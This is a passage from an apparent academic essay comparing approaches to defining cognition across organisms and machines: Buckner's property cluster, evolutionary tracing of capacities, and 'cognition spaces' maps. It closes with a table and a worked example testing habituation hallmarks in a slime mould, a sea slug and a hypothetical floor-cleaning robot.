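Allen is unimpressed, saying that radios, electronic fuel injection and adjustable wing mirrors also cluster in cars and share an electrical system, for a reason that may be no less profound. But the shared system does explain why a flat battery can disable all three. Buckner similarly cites studies in which damage around the hippocampus impairs several kinds of flexibility. If that pattern holds up, it is worth knowing about, even if it doesn't reveal the essence of cognition.

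The eight properties distinguish well between animals because they let us assess each kind of flexibility separately, but they are less useful for simpler organisms. Miłkowski (2017), in *Is Empiricism Empirically False?*, says that the earliest animals with nervous systems might have responded quickly and suitably to their circumstances, but couldn't have learned abstract concepts or combined information from several senses. These animals would fall outside the cluster. He doesn't see this as a reason to reject the cluster, since he thinks different sciences may need different notions of cognition.

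Researchers could give a language-model agent versions of all eight tests, but in Buckner's theory the properties must also come from a shared mechanism. No machine has a hippocampus, but he suggests that mathematical models of what the hippocampus does may describe the mechanism in the right amount of detail, and an engineer could build one of those models into a robot. Whether the robot then belonged to the cluster would depend on how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same.

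The properties may not go together in machines either. GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but couldn't retain new information from one day to the next. If Buckner is right about animals, a crow's results on three of the tests help predict its results on the other five. Researchers would have to run all eight on a machine.

### Tracing capacities through lineages

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims recommend an evolutionary approach instead of a definition-first one. Researchers start with capacities such as memory and ask how far back in the history of life they can trace those capacities or others that did the same job. They still use definitions, but only as starting points that they can revise when the evidence changes.

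Two species can share a capacity because they inherited it from a common ancestor, or because their lineages evolved it separately, which biologists call convergence. For example, the leaves of ferns and flowering plants probably evolved separately from those of clubmosses, but botanists call them all leaves. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims see no reason to treat "cognition" differently, so a slime mould's memory could count as cognition even if it evolved separately from ours.

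A resemblance alone doesn't show which happened. Suppose species A and B are close relatives, C is a more distant relative, and D is more distant still. A and D habituate, while B and C don't. If the common ancestor of all four habituated, the ability was gained once and lost twice. If A and D acquired it separately, there were only two gains. Counting the changes slightly favours separate origins, but the answer could easily reverse if the ability is easier to lose than to gain. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims repeat a warning that researchers tend to favour gains over losses unintentionally.

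Lineages certainly do lose traits. Choanoflagellates are single-celled organisms and the closest living relatives of animals, but they lack some genes that animals use to hold their cells together. A more distant single-celled relative, *Capsaspora*, has those genes. Most likely, the common ancestor had them and choanoflagellates lost them. Simple organisms aren't necessarily primitive, so today's slime moulds may be a poor guide to what our distant ancestors could do.

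This also affects the claim that all life is cognitive. If every organism has inherited the same basic capacities, the last common ancestor of all life must have had them too. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims don't rule that out, but they note that similar behaviour in living species doesn't establish it. They want researchers not to assume either that all organisms are cognitive or that only those with neurons are.

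Similarities that evolved independently can be as informative as inherited ones. Plants and animals evolved complex development separately, so anything their development has in common is more likely to be a general feature of building a large body. Likewise, features shared by forms of memory that arose separately could be general features of memory.

Machines fit this approach poorly. Software has a sort of ancestry, because programmers copy and modify earlier programs, but a family tree of floor-cleaning robots would never join the tree of life. Treating a robot's memory as another separate origin would tell us less than convergence among organisms does, because convergence is informative when lineages haven't copied each other, and engineers often copy from organisms. They based neural networks loosely on the brain, and they train language models on what people have written. If a language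 model reasons like a person, the resemblance may come more from learning from people than from developing the same reasoning independently.

The evolutionary approach is very good at showing how organisms differ and how those differences arose, but it wasn't designed to include machines. It also depends on some agreement about what to trace. A biologist looking for the origin of memory, for example, needs at least a rough idea of what counts as memory.

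### Maps with empty regions

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach that includes machines from the start. It borrows a method from biologists, who sometimes describe living forms by placing them along a few dimensions and looking at which combinations of features exist. The missing combinations can be as interesting as the existing ones, because their absence needs an explanation.

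They draw three such spaces, each with three axes. The first is for systems without neurons, and its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. It includes bacteria, slime moulds and small "living robots" built from animal cells. A few systems with neurons, such as a roundworm, help mark its limits.

The second space covers artificial agents and animals with nervous systems. Its axes are computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. Ants score low as individuals but high on interaction. Machines cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low, and a wide gap separates them from the more capable animals.

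The third space is for pairs of one person and one AI system. In the text, the axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, the person's control over the interaction, and the depth of their exchange, but the diagram's caption lists the person's cognitive complexity instead of control. One simple pair is a floor-cleaning robot and its owner, who keeps control.

Solé and colleagues suggest that a region might be empty because evolution happened never to reach it, because physics prevents it, or because engineers don't know how to build such a system. In the space for systems without neurons, they think the gaps are mostly things that nobody has made yet. But we can't tell why a region is empty just from the fact that it is. If no animal has wheels, for example, wheels may be hard to grow or just not much use on rough ground.

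The size of a gap is also hard to interpret, because the spaces have no metric. In the first space, for example, Solé and colleagues position systems only relative to one another. Suppose three systems rank first, second and third in computational complexity. An artist could place them at 1, 2 and 9 on the axis, which leaves a large gap before the last one, or at 1, 5 and 9, which spaces them evenly. Both drawings show the correct order. A reader can therefore infer from the map that a slime mould is more complex than a bacterium in some respect, but not that it is twice as complex. Some regions would stay empty however the axes were spaced, such as a corner for systems that rank high on one axis and low on another.

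Agency has the most precise definition of any axis. Solé and colleagues define it as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself going. They suggest measuring how far a system is from breaking down, summing this over a period, and seeing how much the total changes when the system chooses its actions differently.

In a much simplified version, a system scores one point for each hour it stays intact. Suppose that over a day a bacterium scores 24 if it swims towards food and 4 if it swims the wrong way, so its choices make a difference of 20. A language model that answers questions on a company's server scores 24 whether its answers are good or bad, so the difference is 0. But a floor-cleaning robot might score 24 if it backs away from the stairs and 6 if it doesn't, a difference of 18, which is close to the bacterium's.

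Solé and colleagues could reply that people can repair or restart a robot, so its mistakes rarely matter for long. If its owner repairs it within an hour, the difference falls from 18 to 1. But by the same reasoning, a hospital patient whose nurses will keep him alive whatever he decides also gets a low score. That may be acceptable for agency in this sense, but it would be strange for cognition, since the patient may still be reasoning, for example to solve a crossword.

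Choosing the axes brings back a definition, or at least parts of one. Solé and colleagues want to move attention away from definitions, but they begin by treating cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. Anyone drawing the maps needs an idea like that to decide to include cells and robots but not teacups. The agency axis adds self-maintenance, which Maturana and others built into their definitions, and this helps explain why machines are so far from animals on the maps.

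But using a trait as an axis does less harm to the comparison than making it a condition in a definition. Restricting cognition to organisms, as Dodig-Crnkovic does, excludes the robot from the comparison. On the map, the robot scores low on agency and high on computation. A reader who thinks self-maintenance is irrelevant can ignore that axis and still use the others.

The maps are better at showing cognition as a matter of degree than at covering every system. A bacterium and a honeybee colony appear in different spaces with different axes. A comparison of all seven systems would need axes that make sense for every one of them and a way to measure positions along those axes.

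### Habituation in a slime mould, a sea slug and a robot

Habituation is a good capacity to try this with, because researchers have a published list of its behavioural hallmarks. *Habituation to pain* credits the first list to Thompson and Spencer. In August 2007, researchers who worked on many different species met to revise it. They made few large changes and added a hallmark about long-lasting effects, as Rankin reports in *Habituation revisited* (2009).

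Their definition of habituation excludes any decline caused by tired senses or muscles. Researchers took a while to agree on this. Earlier work had called the same sort of decline adaptation, extinction or fatigue, and some researchers still use separate definitions for changes inside and outside the brain and spinal cord. So the comparison rests on a definition of habituation, which is much less controversial than any definition of cognition.

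The slime mould's response is its reluctance to cross a bridge containing quinine. The animal example is a sea slug, which pulls in its gill when touched. The robot example is a hypothetical floor cleaner that stops for ten seconds whenever its microphone picks up a loud noise. The table shows how an experimenter could test each of them for nine hallmarks.

| Hallmark | Slime mould | Sea slug | Robot |
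|---|---|---|---|
| The response declines, then levels off | Extra time to cross quinine each day | Seconds the gill stays in after each touch | Seconds it stops after each noise |
| It recovers after a rest | Plain bridges for several days, then quinine | An hour without touches | An hour of quiet |
| It declines faster in later series | Repeat the series after recovery | Same | Same |
| It declines faster when stimuli are more frequent | Two bridges a day or one | Touches every 10 or 100 seconds | Noises every 1 or 10 minutes |
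| It declines faster when stimuli are weaker | Less or more quinine | Lighter or firmer touches | Quieter or louder noises |
| The decline spreads to similar stimuli | A related bitter chemical, then caffeine | A touch nearby, then one further away | A similar noise, then a different one |
| A strong new stimulus restores the response | A bright light, then quinine | A tap on the tail, then a touch | A hard shove, then a noise |
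| That restoring effect wears off | Repeat the light | Repeat the tap | Repeat the shove |
| Some of the decline lasts | Test again a week later | Test again the next day | Test again the next day |

These measurements are in different units, but an experimenter can convert them to a common scale. Suppose an untrained slime mould takes six hours longer to cross a bridge with quinine than a plain one, but only an hour and a half longer after training. It has kept 25% of its original response. A slug whose gill stays withdrawn for 5 seconds instead of 20 has also kept 25%. The experimenter can then compare how many exposures each needed to reach 25%, which is a more exact comparison than a map without a metric allows.

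Whether the robot habituates depends on its program. With an ordinary program, it would stop for ten seconds at every noise until its battery ran out, so it would show none of the hallmarks of habituation. Engineers could instead program it so that each noise shortens the next stop by 30% and every ten minutes of quiet restores half of the lost time.

If the noises come in quick succession, the robot stops for 10 seconds, then 7, then 4.9. A fourth noise right away would stop it for 3.4 seconds, but after an hour of quiet it would stop for 9.9. If the noises come ten minutes apart, the stops shrink much less and level off at about 7.7 seconds. With one stored number, the robot shows a decline that levels off, recovery, and a larger decline when the noises are more frequent.

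It fails other tests. After an hour of quiet, its stored number has almost returned to its starting value, so a second series of noises has nearly the same effect as the first. A noise also weakens its response to a completely different noise as much as to the same noise, and a shove does not restore the response.

Unlike the robot, *Stentor*, the trumpet-shaped cell, habituates faster in a second series, so it must keep at least one record of its past beyond the single number the robot stores. The experimenter can work this out from behaviour alone, without knowing the chemistry or deciding whether either system is cognitive.

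A match is less informative, because the engineers could work through the list, adding a second number that changes more slowly, then a separate record for each kind of noise, and so on until the robot passed every test. It would then behave like a habituating animal because they had built it to match the list. If a robot developed the same behaviour while learning to do something else, that would be more interesting, but it still wouldn't show that the robot's mechanism resembled an animal's.

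The hallmarks can also hide differences between animals. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation sometimes depends on where it took place. An animal that has stopped responding in one place may respond again in another, which suggests that it has associated the stimulus with its surroundings. Two animals could show the same decline in response even if only one had learned anything about the place. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to move them somewhere else, and could test the robot the same way.

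Ruling out fatigue is harder in some systems than in others. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* defines sensory adaptation as reduced sensitivity in the sense organs and motor fatigue as muscle exhaustion. A robot has rough equivalents, such as a dusty microphone and a flat battery, and an engineer can check both directly. A slime mould has no separate sense organs or muscles. The caffeine test ruled out only general fatigue, so the slime mould could still have become less able to detect quinine in particular. If a bright light immediately restored its aversion to quinine, that would be good evidence that it could detect quinine all along.

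*Learning in Plants* applies a similar list of characteristics to *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed, so the method isn't limited to organisms that move around. It could also extend to a language-model agent. Researchers might repeatedly send the agent the same irrelevant warning and count the words in each reply. They would have to interpret recovery carefully, because if the agent responds fully again in a new conversation, that may be only because the software has deleted the old one.

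If the slime mould, the sea slug and the improved robot all passed every test, the experimenter would know that they change their responses to repeated stimulation in the same ways, and which does so fastest. To find out whether the slime mould and the slug inherited the ability from a common ancestor, biologists would also have to study their relatives and the molecules involved. Someone who thinks cognition requires concepts would still say that none of the three had shown any.

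The results also wouldn't rank the three systems overall. A robot that maps a house and plans its route might not habituate at all, stopping at the ten-thousandth noise as it did at the first, while a slime mould can habituate but doesn't plan a route through a house. To compare them more fully, researchers would need similar lists for planning, decision making and other capacities. Those lists may be harder to write, because habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning and researchers have been describing it since 1887.
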